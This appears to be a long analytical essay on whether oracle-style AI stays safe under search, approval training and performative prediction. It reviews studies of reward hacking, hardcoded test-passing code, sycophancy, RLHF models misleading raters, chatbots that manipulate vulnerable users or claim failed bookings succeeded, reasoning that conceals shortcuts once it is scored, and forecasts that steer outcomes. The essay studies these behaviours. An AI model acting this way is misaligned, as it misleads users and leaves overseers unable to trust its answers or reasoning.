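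More search can make results better or worse. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four possible patterns as search increases: steady improvement, improvement followed by decline, decline followed by improvement, and immediate decline. It calls the point where improvement turns into decline the hacking threshold.

### Code that passes the tests

A search can exploit a score even when the score isn't learned. Suppose someone asks for a function that sorts names and includes the five lists that the grader will use. A real sorting algorithm passes all five tests, but so does code that recognizes the lists and prints stored answers. A search that counts only passed tests would rank the two equally.

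A scoring guide in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) defines hardcoding to include direct lookups, chains of conditions keyed to the test inputs, and code presented as a general solution to an impossible task when it handles only the examples. A system can do all of this in a single answer, because the loophole is in the text of the code. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) found that nearly every frontier model tested tried to recover a hidden answer on hard problems, but these models were agents that could search files, so they are less like an oracle.

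### What a reviewer can catch

The main reply to Yudkowsky relies on a person reviewing the plan before anything happens. Similarly, a bad wing design hurts nobody if engineers test it before building it.

Review works best when the reviewer can measure the result instead of relying on the planner's prediction. Ma and Zhao proved that if every final conclusion rests on real tests, errors in the learned model can waste tests but can't invalidate the conclusion, beyond the small error rate the tests allow. In one experiment, they used a deliberately biased model to propose settings for a program. When they relied on the model without testing, the predicted result was 0.43 but the actual result was 0.34. When they tested its proposals and recommended only the best tested one, the bias slowed the search but didn't distort the recommendation. With proposals from a model trained without this bias,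 the search reached the target after 94 real tests, compared with 204 for random proposals.

A hospital director can rarely do this, because the real test of a plan to reorganize surgery is to carry it out. Trying it in one department would help, though it could miss harms that develop slowly or appear only when every department takes part. Otherwise the director has to judge the plan by what people already know. This should catch the phone call scheme, whose harm is plain from its description. It is much less likely to catch a timetable of 4,000 appointments in which some unforeseen interaction leaves the sickest patients until last.

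Review also becomes less reliable with repetition. Suppose a reviewer stops 99 of every 100 harmful plans, and after each rejection the director adds a constraint and asks again, as Karnofsky suggested. If a hundred plans in a row are harmful in unrelated ways, the chance that the reviewer approves at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Asking repeatedly can therefore select a plan whose harm the reviewer misses, even if nobody tries to deceive the reviewer.

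If approval counts toward its score, a planner that can predict the reviewer's decision could make the same selection before it outputs anything. The director would then see only one plan, already chosen to pass review. Training that rewards answers for pleasing a rater creates similar pressure.

Testing the reviewer on ordinary plans wouldn't reveal the problem, just as random settings didn't distinguish Ma and Zhao's two models. Ma and Zhao recommend testing only the candidates that win the search. By their calculation, it takes about 300 such tests to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of winners fail. A hospital could test its reviewers on 300 top-ranked plans, but it would need an independent way to tell which plans were harmful.

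### The case for keeping a person in the loop

Supporters of tools can accept these limits and still think that plans are much safer than actions, because a planning oracle's first serious mistake appears in a written plan rather than in the hospital. One LessWrong commenter saw this feedback as the main benefit of Karnofsky's approach, since designers could examine many bad suggestions, whereas a powerful agent might give them only one chance. Karnofsky thought the system would be safe with a well-meaning user, particularly one willing to let other people impose checks. He worried more about a greedy or malicious user, whose own review of the plans would be no safeguard.

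Karnofsky was also more optimistic than Yudkowsky about making complicated software understandable. Yudkowsky pointed to the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest for predicting film ratings. It blended 107 algorithms, which he thought would make any particular prediction hard to explain. Karnofsky's intuition was that its developers had good interfaces for seeing why it made each recommendation.

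Another defense is that advanced planning software may not be a single planner pursuing one score. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, observes that studies of superintelligence have typically treated an AI as a rational agent, an abstraction that began as an idealized model of human decision makers. If advanced planning software doesn't fit that model, there is less reason to expect it to select plans for their effect on a reviewer. But the wing and best-of-*n* results don't depend on that model, because they involved ordinary programs that exploited their scores without representing a reviewer.

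Yudkowsky wanted specialists to work out how much safety human approval adds, and admitted that he had made little progress in stating this precisely. The later evidence suggests that approval adds most when reviewers can test a plan independently of the score that selected it, as wing designers can. It adds less when reviewers have only the planner's description, and nothing when software carries out the plan without waiting for their approval.

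## What does an oracle learn when it is rewarded for approval?

In approval training, developers use people's ratings of an oracle's answers to train the next version. This can lead an oracle to favor persuasive answers, even if it never compares two answers, because a rating measures what the rater believes.

### How approval rewards persuasion

Suppose the hospital director asks why patients wait longest for knee surgery. The true answer is that two operating theaters stand empty on Fridays. A rater reads the oracle's answer and scores it 1 for approval or 0 for rejection. The rater hasn't visited the theaters and has only a few minutes and perhaps some documents with which to judge the answer, so the score depends on whether the rater believes it.

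Training then makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely, which reinforces every feature that made those answers more convincing to the rater. Accuracy is one of these features, since raters do catch errors, but so are a confident tone, neat headings and exact-looking figures. An oracle that doesn't know the truth can therefore still raise its score through presentation.

In an invented example, a rater approves every correct answer but catches 70% of errors in plain answers and only 40% in confident, well-formatted ones. If approval gives a reward of 1, a wrong answer earns 0.3 on average when plain and 0.6 when polished. A correct answer earns 1 either way, so accuracy still earns the most. But polish doubles the average reward for a wrong answer and shrinks the advantage of being right from 0.7 to 0.4.

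The effect compounds over rounds of training. Suppose one in ten of the oracle's wrong answers is polished at first, and each round multiplies the relative frequency of each style by its average score. If polished wrong answers score twice as high on average as the others, the odds that a wrong answer is polished double every round, from 1:9 to 16:9 after four rounds. By then 64% of the wrong answers are polished, although the oracle has learned nothing about surgery.

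Polish also changes when guessing earns more than admitting ignorance. If raters approve "I don't know" half the time, it earns 0.5. A plain guess with probability *q* of being right earns *q* + 0.3(1 − *q*), which exceeds 0.5 only when *q* is above about 29%. A polished guess earns at least 0.6 even when it is certain to be wrong, so training favors it over "I don't know" however unlikely it is to be right.

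A falsehood can earn more approval than the truth only if raters reject some correct answers. They might do so if they work at the hospital and dislike hearing about the empty theaters. If they approve the true explanation only half the time, a polished falsehood earns more. Training then leads the oracle to a loophole, because its answers win approval but misinform the director.

Developers rarely have enough raters to score every answer during training, so they train a reward model to imitate the raters' scoring. The reward model picks up the raters' blind spots and adds errors of its own. Its own errors are often easier to deal with, because people can recognize and reject an answer that only the reward model overrates. If an answer exploits a weakness that the reward model shares with the raters, both will score it as an improvement.

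### Do raters prefer agreement?

A model is sycophantic when it tells users what they already believe or want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found this behavior consistently in five AI assistants on four kinds of writing task. It then looked for a cause in existing human preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes chose convincingly written sycophantic answers over correct ones, and optimizing answers for a reward model's score sometimes made them less truthful.

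Agreement isn't always a fault, however, because users are often right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated appropriate from inappropriate agreement in three collections of human ratings. They had a language model grade responses on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, then compared the responses that people preferred with the alternatives:

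| Source of the ratings | Preferred response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid workers playing the user) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (users comparing two models' answers) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The preference for agreement is modest in the first two collections and almost absent in the third. Much of it appears in cases where the user's claim was valid. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the results depend heavily on who is rating. Chatbot Arena's raters preferred the more agreeable response by 23.4 percentage points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly preferred the less agreeable one.

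These figures make it hard to argue that raters simply like flattery. But even a weak preference for it may be harmful, because training can amplify it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a model rewarded for agreeing with correct users may also learn to associate agreement in general with reward.

Replacing human raters with a language model doesn't necessarily help. In another experiment, the same team chose values such as empathy and social harmony because they were likely to make an automated judge favor sycophantic answers. After 1,000 training steps, a small model trained on rubrics that emphasized these values agreed inappropriately 2.95 points more often than one trained on rubrics that suppressed them. Randomly chosen values sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

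Across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points. This was the largest effect measured, and it required no training. An oracle can therefore become more sycophantic just because it has more information about the person asking.

### More convincing but no more correct

Sycophancy concerns what the user already thinks. A more general worry is that feedback training makes wrong answers harder to catch. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using ordinary training methods and without asking the models to mislead anyone.

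Wen and colleagues studied two models. One answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments), picking one of two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs for difficult coding problems. The researchers recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python to judge answers the models gave before and after training, using 250 questions per task. Raters had three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program, which they could run on their own tests. They earned more for correct judgments and didn't know which version of the model had produced an answer.

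For the reading task, the team tried two reward models. One imitated people who had judged arguments about such passages without a time limit, and the other imitated Chatbot Arena votes. The programming reward depended only on whether a program passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that the students mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before → after | Share of wrong answers that raters accepted, before → after |
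|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, untimed judgments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely changed. In the first row, raters choosing between two options ended up less accurate than a coin flip. The last row means that the share of faulty programs raters caught fell from about 70% to 52%, so the rater in the invented example is plausible.

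Like the original, the trained reading model made up evidence, but its inventions were more relevant and its arguments no longer wandered between the two options. In one case, it supported a wrong answer with invented statistics, which the rater cited as a reason to agree. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, with fewer separate functions, so the students had to rely on their tests. One of its faulty programs passed all of the rater's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's faulty program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but was easier to catch.

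In the programming task, passing the two easiest tests correlated with the students' judgments (0.59) almost as well as the students' judgments correlated with one another (0.63), and better than actual correctness did (0.49). This weakens the objection that the reward built in the weakness it was meant to reveal. The raters' limited time is a more serious concern, because the correct reading answers came from people with no time limit, and raters with more time would presumably have caught more errors. However, the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and still made more mistakes.

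Looking inside the model didn't solve the problem either. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that reads a network's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on their own programming model. The models in these experiments had about seven billion parameters and are far behind today's, so the exact percentages may not carry over.

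### When users do the rating

Developers can also collect ratings directly from users, which is cheaper than paying raters. The model then also has information about the person whose approval it is rewarded for.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the chatbot acted as a therapist and users described a harmful urge, such as a temptation to use drugs. Most users gave good ratings for sound advice, but a small group, described as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, gave good ratings for encouraging the urge. Even when this group made up only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognize its members and encourage them, while still advising everyone else properly. The trained chatbot showed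 no difference from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

In another setting, a booking tool failed, and users who heard about the error tended to give bad ratings, so the chatbot learned to say the booking had succeeded. Williams and colleagues then had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The lies stopped, but the chatbot began steering users away from booking at all, for instance by asking whether they were sure about New York in this weather. The chatbot had learned a nearest unblocked strategy from the filtered examples.

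Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behavior in the therapy setting, though it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests. When the chatbot had a private space for reasoning, it almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user.

These results all come from simulated users in situations chosen because harm seemed likely, so they are evidence of what such training can produce, but not of how often it does. Williams and colleagues also note that a model usually has no information about a paid rater, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general.

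A milder case occurred with real users in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI started withdrawing the update three days after the rollout finished. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

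Before release, OpenAI tried the new version on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model because of the users' response. The trial was very unlikely to reveal sycophancy, because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the case doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings because the company changed several things at once, including how the model used memory.

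*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, gives a better idea of what users reward. The researchers first tested 11 leading models on 2,000 posts from an online forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In one, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't.

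People whose chatbot took their side were about 25% more convinced that they were in the right and about 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. Across the experiments, participants also rated the sycophantic responses 9% to 15% higher in quality. They trusted the model more, were more inclined to use it again, and often described it as "objective" or "fair". Telling participants whether the advice came from a person or an AI didn't reduce its effect on their judgment.

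The study compared taking someone's side with disapproving and had no neutral condition, so part of the difference may reflect a dislike of criticism. This matters little for approval training, because users will rate the chatbot that takes their side higher whether they like support or dislike criticism.

### Does training for persuasion lower accuracy?

Approval of an answer depends on its persuasiveness as well as other qualities, such as clarity and relevance. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied persuasion alone. They used 19 models to try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues, and participants reported their opinions before and after the conversation.

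The most effective training method was best-of-*n* sampling, which generated at least 12 replies per turn and used the one that a reward model predicted would most change the participant's mind. It raised the persuasive effect of two open models by 2.32 points on average. An eight-billion-parameter model went from moving opinions by about 6 points to about 9, at least matching a much larger version of GPT-4o. The gain was smaller for models that their developers had already trained extensively.

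Persuasive conversations were full of claims presented as fact. Models instructed to focus on information were more persuasive than models instructed to tell stories or appeal to the listener's moral values. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of opinion change. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 of the claims and found that the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also systematically made them less accurate.

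These models were told to argue for one side, which an oracle normally isn't, so the study doesn't measure how much ordinary approval training reduces accuracy. It does show that a system can become more persuasive in conversations with real people by making more claims, even while getting more of them wrong.

### Written reasoning adapts to its reader

A director who doubts an answer can ask how the oracle reached it. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. But training can shape this reasoning to win the reader's approval, just as it can shape the answers.

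Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), quoted on LessWrong in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which the reward depended partly on a model's written reasoning. The model sometimes took shortcuts that earned reward without doing the task properly. During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

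In a comparable run, the reasoning was hidden from the scorer, and mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. That is good evidence that scoring the reasoning caused the drop in the first run. The first run was small and didn't contribute to any released model, so it is weak evidence about how honest Gemini's reasoning is in general.

Presumably, reasoning that mentioned a shortcut tended to earn less reward, so the model mentioned shortcuts less often, much as the booking chatbot stopped mentioning errors. An oracle's explanations would likewise lose their value as evidence if training rewarded them for satisfying readers.

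In December, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered a report that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This is encouraging, but a model that does its tasks properly could still flatter its users.

### Rewarding something other than belief

If the problem is that reward depends on what raters believe, the cleanest alternative developers can try is to reward correctness that a program or an answer key can check. A wrong answer then gets no reward, however well it reads. When Wen and colleagues trained models this way as a comparison, the models got more answers right, and their remaining wrong answers misled raters far less often.

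Checking answers removes the reward for persuasion only where the check applies, though. The programming model was rewarded for passing two tests, so it learned to pass those two. Someone can check whether a theater is empty on Fridays, but no answer key shows whether a reorganization is wise, so developers tend to use ratings for such questions. Combining the two kinds of reward brings persuasion back. OpenAI already took correctness into account when training GPT-4o, and the update became sycophantic after OpenAI added users' ratings to the reward.

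In debate, two models argue for different answers, and each is rewarded if a human rater picks its side. Either model can point out the other's invented statistics, which a hurried rater would miss. In the earlier example, suppose the opponent's criticism helps the rater detect 80% of errors in polished answers instead of 40%. A polished wrong answer then earns 0.2 instead of 0.6. If the opponent also persuades the rater to reject one in five correct answers, a correct answer earns 0.8, and the advantage of being right rises from 0.4 to 0.6.

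Debate therefore makes it harder to persuade someone of a falsehood but still rewards persuasion, since winning means convincing the judge. It works well if true claims are generally easier to defend than false ones. That seems likely when a quotation or a short calculation can settle the point, but doubtful when the truth is complicated and the error is simple and appealing. Wen and colleagues mention debate among several ways of using models to help raters, and complain that most research on these methods has not tested whether they catch subtle, misleading errors. Giving raters more time, recruiting a more varied group or filtering the data with another model can also make a false answer less likely to win approval, but the oracle is still rewarded for approval.

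A third remedy is to delay the rating until the outcome is known. If the oracle predicts in January that opening the theaters will bring the typical wait below ten weeks by June, the developers can score the forecast in June against the hospital's records. This also removes the reward for merely being believed, because confident wording doesn't affect the score.

Delaying feedback helps only if the rater learns the facts in the meantime. In its first statement about GPT-4o, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback". But asking the same users a week later might not have helped, because the people in the *Science* experiment had become more convinced that they were right and might well have given the same rating again. Many questions are never settled by the facts. If the director rejects a plan, nobody finds out whether it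 would have worked, and June's figures alone can't show why patients were waiting in January.

Bengio and colleagues avoid ratings altogether and train their predictor on data that separate what people said from what was so.

Delayed rating has another weakness when the answer can affect the outcome being rated. In one of Williams and colleagues' settings, simulated users asked a chatbot whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, then decided, and rated the chatbot later in the conversation. Users who went ahead had a pleasant experience at first and gave higher ratings. The chatbot learned to leave out the dangers, which made users much more likely to go ahead. Williams and colleagues call the setup unrealistic, but the simulated users did have the experiences they rated, and the chatbot got higher ratings by changing what they did.

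## Can a predictor gain by changing what it predicts?

If developers score an oracle's January forecast against the hospital's records in June, they no longer reward it for merely sounding right. But the director and staff read the forecast in January, and their response affects what ends up in the records. Researchers use the term "performative prediction" for a forecast that changes the probability of the event it predicts. A system scored on accuracy can then do well either by estimating the event correctly or by making the event easier to estimate.

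### Public forecasts that stay true

In 1928, long before anyone proposed an oracle, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasting was impossible. He reasoned that a forecast with enough authority and reach would change what people did and so make itself wrong. Twenty years later, the sociologist Robert Merton wrote about the reverse case, the self-fulfilling prophecy.

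In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, who studied prices, and Herbert Simon, who studied elections, answered Morgenstern. They argued that a forecaster who allows for the public's reaction can, in principle, find a forecast that will still come true once it is published. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) explains the argument with a drawing.

The reaction function *f*(*p*) is the probability of the event once somebody has announced the probability *p*. Its graph fits in a square with the announced probability along the bottom and the resulting probability up the side. If the graph runs from the left edge to the right edge without a break, it must touch the diagonal where the two probabilities are equal. At that point *f*(*p*) = *p*, so the forecast is still correct after everyone has read it. Such a forecast is self-consistent, and mathematicians call it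 a fixed point.

The argument fails if the line can jump, as it might when a school gives extra help to every pupil whose forecast falls below a cutoff. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) showed that a forecaster can avoid this problem by choosing at random between several forecasts. An algorithm can then efficiently find forecasts that match the outcomes on average, however people react.

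Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) had brought the problem into machine learning in a paper also titled *Performative Prediction*. In one of their examples, a bank estimates that a borrower is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They call a predictor performatively stable if no other predictor would have a lower error on the outcomes that this one causes. They call it performatively optimal if it has the lowest error when each predictor is judged on the outcomes it causes. For a single probability, a stable forecast is a self-consistent one, but the optimal forecast is usually a different number.

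### Why a false forecast can score better

Suppose the hospital opens its empty theaters on Fridays, but the sessions will last only if enough anesthetists volunteer. The anesthetists read the oracle's forecast before deciding, and few of them want to join a scheme that is about to collapse. Let the event be that the sessions are still running in June, and let the reaction function be

*f*(*p*) = 0.2 + 0.5*p*

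The self-consistent forecast is 0.4, because 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4.

The developers score the forecast by its squared error. If the sessions survive, the error is (1 − *p*)², and if they don't, it is *p*². The expected loss is therefore

*f*(*p*)(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *f*(*p*))*p*² = (*p* − *f*(*p*))² + *f*(*p*)(1 − *f*(*p*))

The first term on the right measures how far the forecast is from the truth. The second measures how uncertain the event remains, and is largest when the chance is 50% and zero when the event is certain or impossible.

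| Forecast announced | Chance that the sessions survive | Loss from inaccuracy | Loss from uncertainty | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 40% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 70% | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

The true forecast has a loss of 0.24. A forecast that the sessions have no chance of surviving is wrong by 20 percentage points, but it has the lowest loss of any forecast, 0.20. Announcing it also halves the chance that the sessions survive. A system that searches for the lowest expected loss will therefore discourage the anesthetists, although its score includes no term for anesthetists or patients. This is a loophole in the ordinary sense, because the developers wanted a low error as a sign that the oracle was informing the hospital.

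The earlier calculation, in which minimizing squared error led to an honest report, assumed that the true probability was fixed. Most of the theory of proper scoring rules, which are scores designed to make honest reporting the best policy, makes the same assumption. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces an explicit statement of the assumption to a 1956 paper by McCarthy.

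The Friday example is typical. At a self-consistent forecast, the expected loss changes with *p* at the rate *f*′(*p*)(1 − 2*p*), where *f*′ is the slope of the reaction function. This rate is zero only if the forecast has no influence at that point or the event has exactly an even chance. Otherwise, the predictor can lower its expected loss by misreporting slightly in one direction.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) proved a general version in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. For any smooth, strictly proper scoring rule, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent when the reaction function is drawn at random from a reasonably smooth distribution. This result excludes forecasts of complete certainty.

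They also showed that, for a yes-or-no question scored by squared error, the best-scoring forecast differs from the real probability by at most half the slope. If raising the forecast by 10 percentage points moves the real probability by one point, the slope is 0.1 and the gap is at most five points. With the slope of 0.5 in the Friday example, the gap can reach 25 points.

Changing the scoring rule helps only partly. For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues found rules that make the error arbitrarily small, but these rules make accuracy enormously more important at some probabilities than at others. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every reaction function of a given sensitivity. They generated random reaction functions with five outcomes and found the best forecast under squared error for 948 of them. These forecasts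 were on average 0.10 from the truth. For comparison, two forecasts that are certain of different outcomes are about 1.41 apart.

### Several true answers to one question

Even if engineers could make a system report only self-consistent forecasts, it might have several to choose from. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) describes a founder who asks an oracle how likely her company is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer, and it will affect how much money they provide and how hard everyone works. If the oracle announces 0.1, the chance becomes 10%, and if it announces 0.9, the chance becomes 90%. Announcing 0.8 is also self-consistent, but unstable.

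Heitzig gives a formula for the reaction function, from which the expected squared error of each report follows:

| Forecast announced | Chance of success afterwards | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 80% | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 90% | 0.09 |
| 1 | 95% | 0.05 |

Three of these forecasts, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, are true once the oracle has announced them. Scoring for accuracy rules out 0.8 because it leaves more uncertainty than the other two, but 0.1 and 0.9 tie exactly. The company is nine times as likely to succeed if the oracle announces 0.9 as it is if the oracle announces 0.1. If the system may also report falsely, telling the founder that she will certainly fail ties with telling her that she will certainly succeed.

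Forecasts don't always tie, and a predictor can score best by causing harm. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. The self-consistent forecasts are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Under squared error, however, their formula gives the lowest expected loss, about 0.05, to forecasting that a run is certain, which makes the chance of a run about 95%. The best reassuring forecast, roughly 3%, has a loss of about 0.08.

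Heitzig doesn't regard influence itself as the problem, since people consult an oracle in order to act on what they learn. The danger is in the choice between answers, because a capable system could bend any loose rule for choosing toward outcomes that it favors. (Heitzig's own proposal is to report a set of probabilities by a rule fixed in advance.)

Perdomo draws almost the opposite lesson from similar mathematics. In one example, a forecaster who stays close to 50% is almost perfectly calibrated (the event happens about as often as forecast) but has a squared error of about 0.25. Announcing either 0 or 1 would cut the error to 0.01. Perdomo concludes that a good predictor has to steer events as well as describe them.

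That makes sense if somebody has chosen which outcomes to aim for. Perdomo points out that hospitals predict illness to prevent it, and that the loss function can include such goals. But scoring a predictor only on accuracy rewards it for steering events toward whatever is predictable. If developers add a measure of which outcomes are good, they have to specify what they want from the world, which an oracle was supposed to make unnecessary.

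### Calculating an effect and being trained into one

A system could exploit its influence by estimating *f*(*p*) for each possible report, calculating the expected loss and announcing the report with the lowest. It would then be following the outcome rule, with low error as the outcome. It could announce 0 for the Friday sessions on its first day, even if it had never seen a forecast affect anything.

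Training can also push a system toward the same report even if the system doesn't represent anesthetists or their reactions. Whether this happens depends on how the developers use the results.

In ordinary retraining, developers treat the latest results as fixed data and fit the next version to them. Suppose many hospitals run Friday sessions, and the first version announces 0 to all of them. The sessions survive at 20% of the hospitals, so the second version announces 0.2. They then survive at 30%, so the third announces 0.3. Later versions announce 0.35 and 0.375, approaching the true forecast of 0.4. Retraining therefore corrects the false forecast of 0, even though it gave the predictor an advantage. Perdomo and colleagues showed that the forecasts can fail to settle if outcomes react too strongly to them.

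But retraining doesn't search for a good fixed point. If the founder's oracle starts at 0.4, successive versions announce about 0.31, 0.23 and 0.17, and end up near 0.1. If it starts at 0.85, they end up near 0.9. The starting point determines whether she succeeds, and retraining never compares the two results. Oesterheld and colleagues consider retraining safer than a system that selects its fixed point to raise its score.

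Selecting between versions has the opposite effect, as it did when a firm chose its predictor by comparing hospitals' waiting times. If the developers give versions that announce 0, 0.4 and 1 to separate groups of hospitals and select the one with the lowest error, they will select the one that announces 0.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists four ways a predictor could come to steer outcomes without anyone deliberately training it to. One is selection of this kind, including selection by economic competition. A model could also search over its own reports, either by design or because it learned to. It could learn from historical data and begin steering only when its forecasts start to affect outcomes. Or developers could build powerful models by some method other than the usual one of gradually adjusting a network's parameters.

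### Hidden incentives to shift the data

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested how selection changes what a system learns. They call an incentive hidden if influencing the data would improve a system's performance but the system doesn't learn to do it. Changing the training method can reveal the incentive even though the performance measure stays the same.

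In the simplest test, a system repeatedly predicts two random numbers that each average zero. The best prediction for each is zero. But if the system predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes easy to predict. The system can therefore accept a larger error now to get a smaller one later.

With ordinary training, the systems almost never learned to make a bad prediction that would make the next round easier. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a system and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, the systems often learned to make the bad prediction.

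Their second test adapted the prisoner's dilemma so that a system plays against its own previous move. Defecting always scores half a point more than cooperating in the current round, but it lowers the next round's score by a full point. The researchers set the system to maximize only the current round's score, so it should always have defected. Under population-based training, many systems learned to cooperate instead. So did some systems trained by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience and involves no selection between copies. In three of five Q-learning runs, the systems settled on cooperating 80% to 90% of the time.

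The Q-learning failures show that avoiding selection isn't enough. Those systems usually repeated their previous move, so cooperation tended to occur in rounds that followed cooperation, when rewards were higher. The learning method credited the current move with a benefit that the previous one had produced.

Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender that predicted which article a user would click. Seeing an article increased a user's interest in similar ones, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. The recommender could therefore become more accurate by learning users' tastes, by changing those tastes or by driving away users whose clicks it predicted badly.

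Population-based training made the recommender more accurate sooner. It also changed users' interests faster and further, and the mix of users faster. Even without it, the audience typically shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. Among recommenders of equal accuracy, population-based training caused more shift only when accuracy was above 60%. Below that, it caused less, which suggests that a system has to be fairly good at its task before it can exploit the incentive.

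These were very small systems in artificial worlds that the researchers built to include the effect. The results show that a routine change in training can reveal an incentive to shift the data, but they don't show how often this happens in commercial recommenders or large language models. The chatbot that left out the dangers of smoking is related evidence from a language model, but its reward was based on users' ratings rather than accuracy.

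### Training only on the past

Developers could remove the feedback loop by training a predictor only on old records, which its forecasts never influenced. Rubi and Johannes point out in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that such records don't determine how the system will behave once people read its forecasts.

Several policies would fit the records equally well, including reporting the estimated probability of each outcome and reporting whatever will maximize the score. These two give identical answers when forecasts have no influence, so training on old records can't distinguish them. They differ after release, when forecasts can affect outcomes. Suppose that announcing either an 80% or a 30% chance of A would make that the actual probability. A predictor that maximizes its score would announce 80%, because that leaves less uncertainty about the outcome and so gives a better expected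 score. A predictor that reports its estimated probability could truthfully announce either number, so it needs some other way to choose.

Rubi and Johannes give a reason to expect the truthful policy. Both policies have to estimate the probabilities, but the score maximizer also has to do another calculation, which doesn't raise its score during training. If training favors simpler policies, it should leave that calculation out. This is plausible but not very reassuring, because the extra calculation doesn't lower the score on the old records either.

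It is also uncertain how many forecasts the system takes into account. A myopic predictor considers each forecast alone, but a non-myopic one might lower its total error by steering people toward easy questions or discouraging them from asking more. It might also try to make an earlier forecast come true by using a later one to influence events.

One commenter thought oracles would obviously be myopic by default and wondered why anyone would discuss the alternatives at length. An author replied that myopia was more likely than not, but that nothing in training favored it and no available test could confirm it. The commenter's expectation seems reasonable for a system that only fits old records, but less so if developers later select or retrain the system on the results of its forecasts.

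### Weather, markets and advice to one person

The gain from steering depends on how steeply the reaction function slopes. For tomorrow's rain, the slope is essentially zero. Announcing a 70% chance may persuade people to carry umbrellas, but it doesn't affect the weather, so the honest forecast has the lowest expected loss. The slope also depends on the exact question. Forecasting where a hurricane will land doesn't affect its path, but forecasting how many people it will kill can lead to an evacuation that lowers the death toll.

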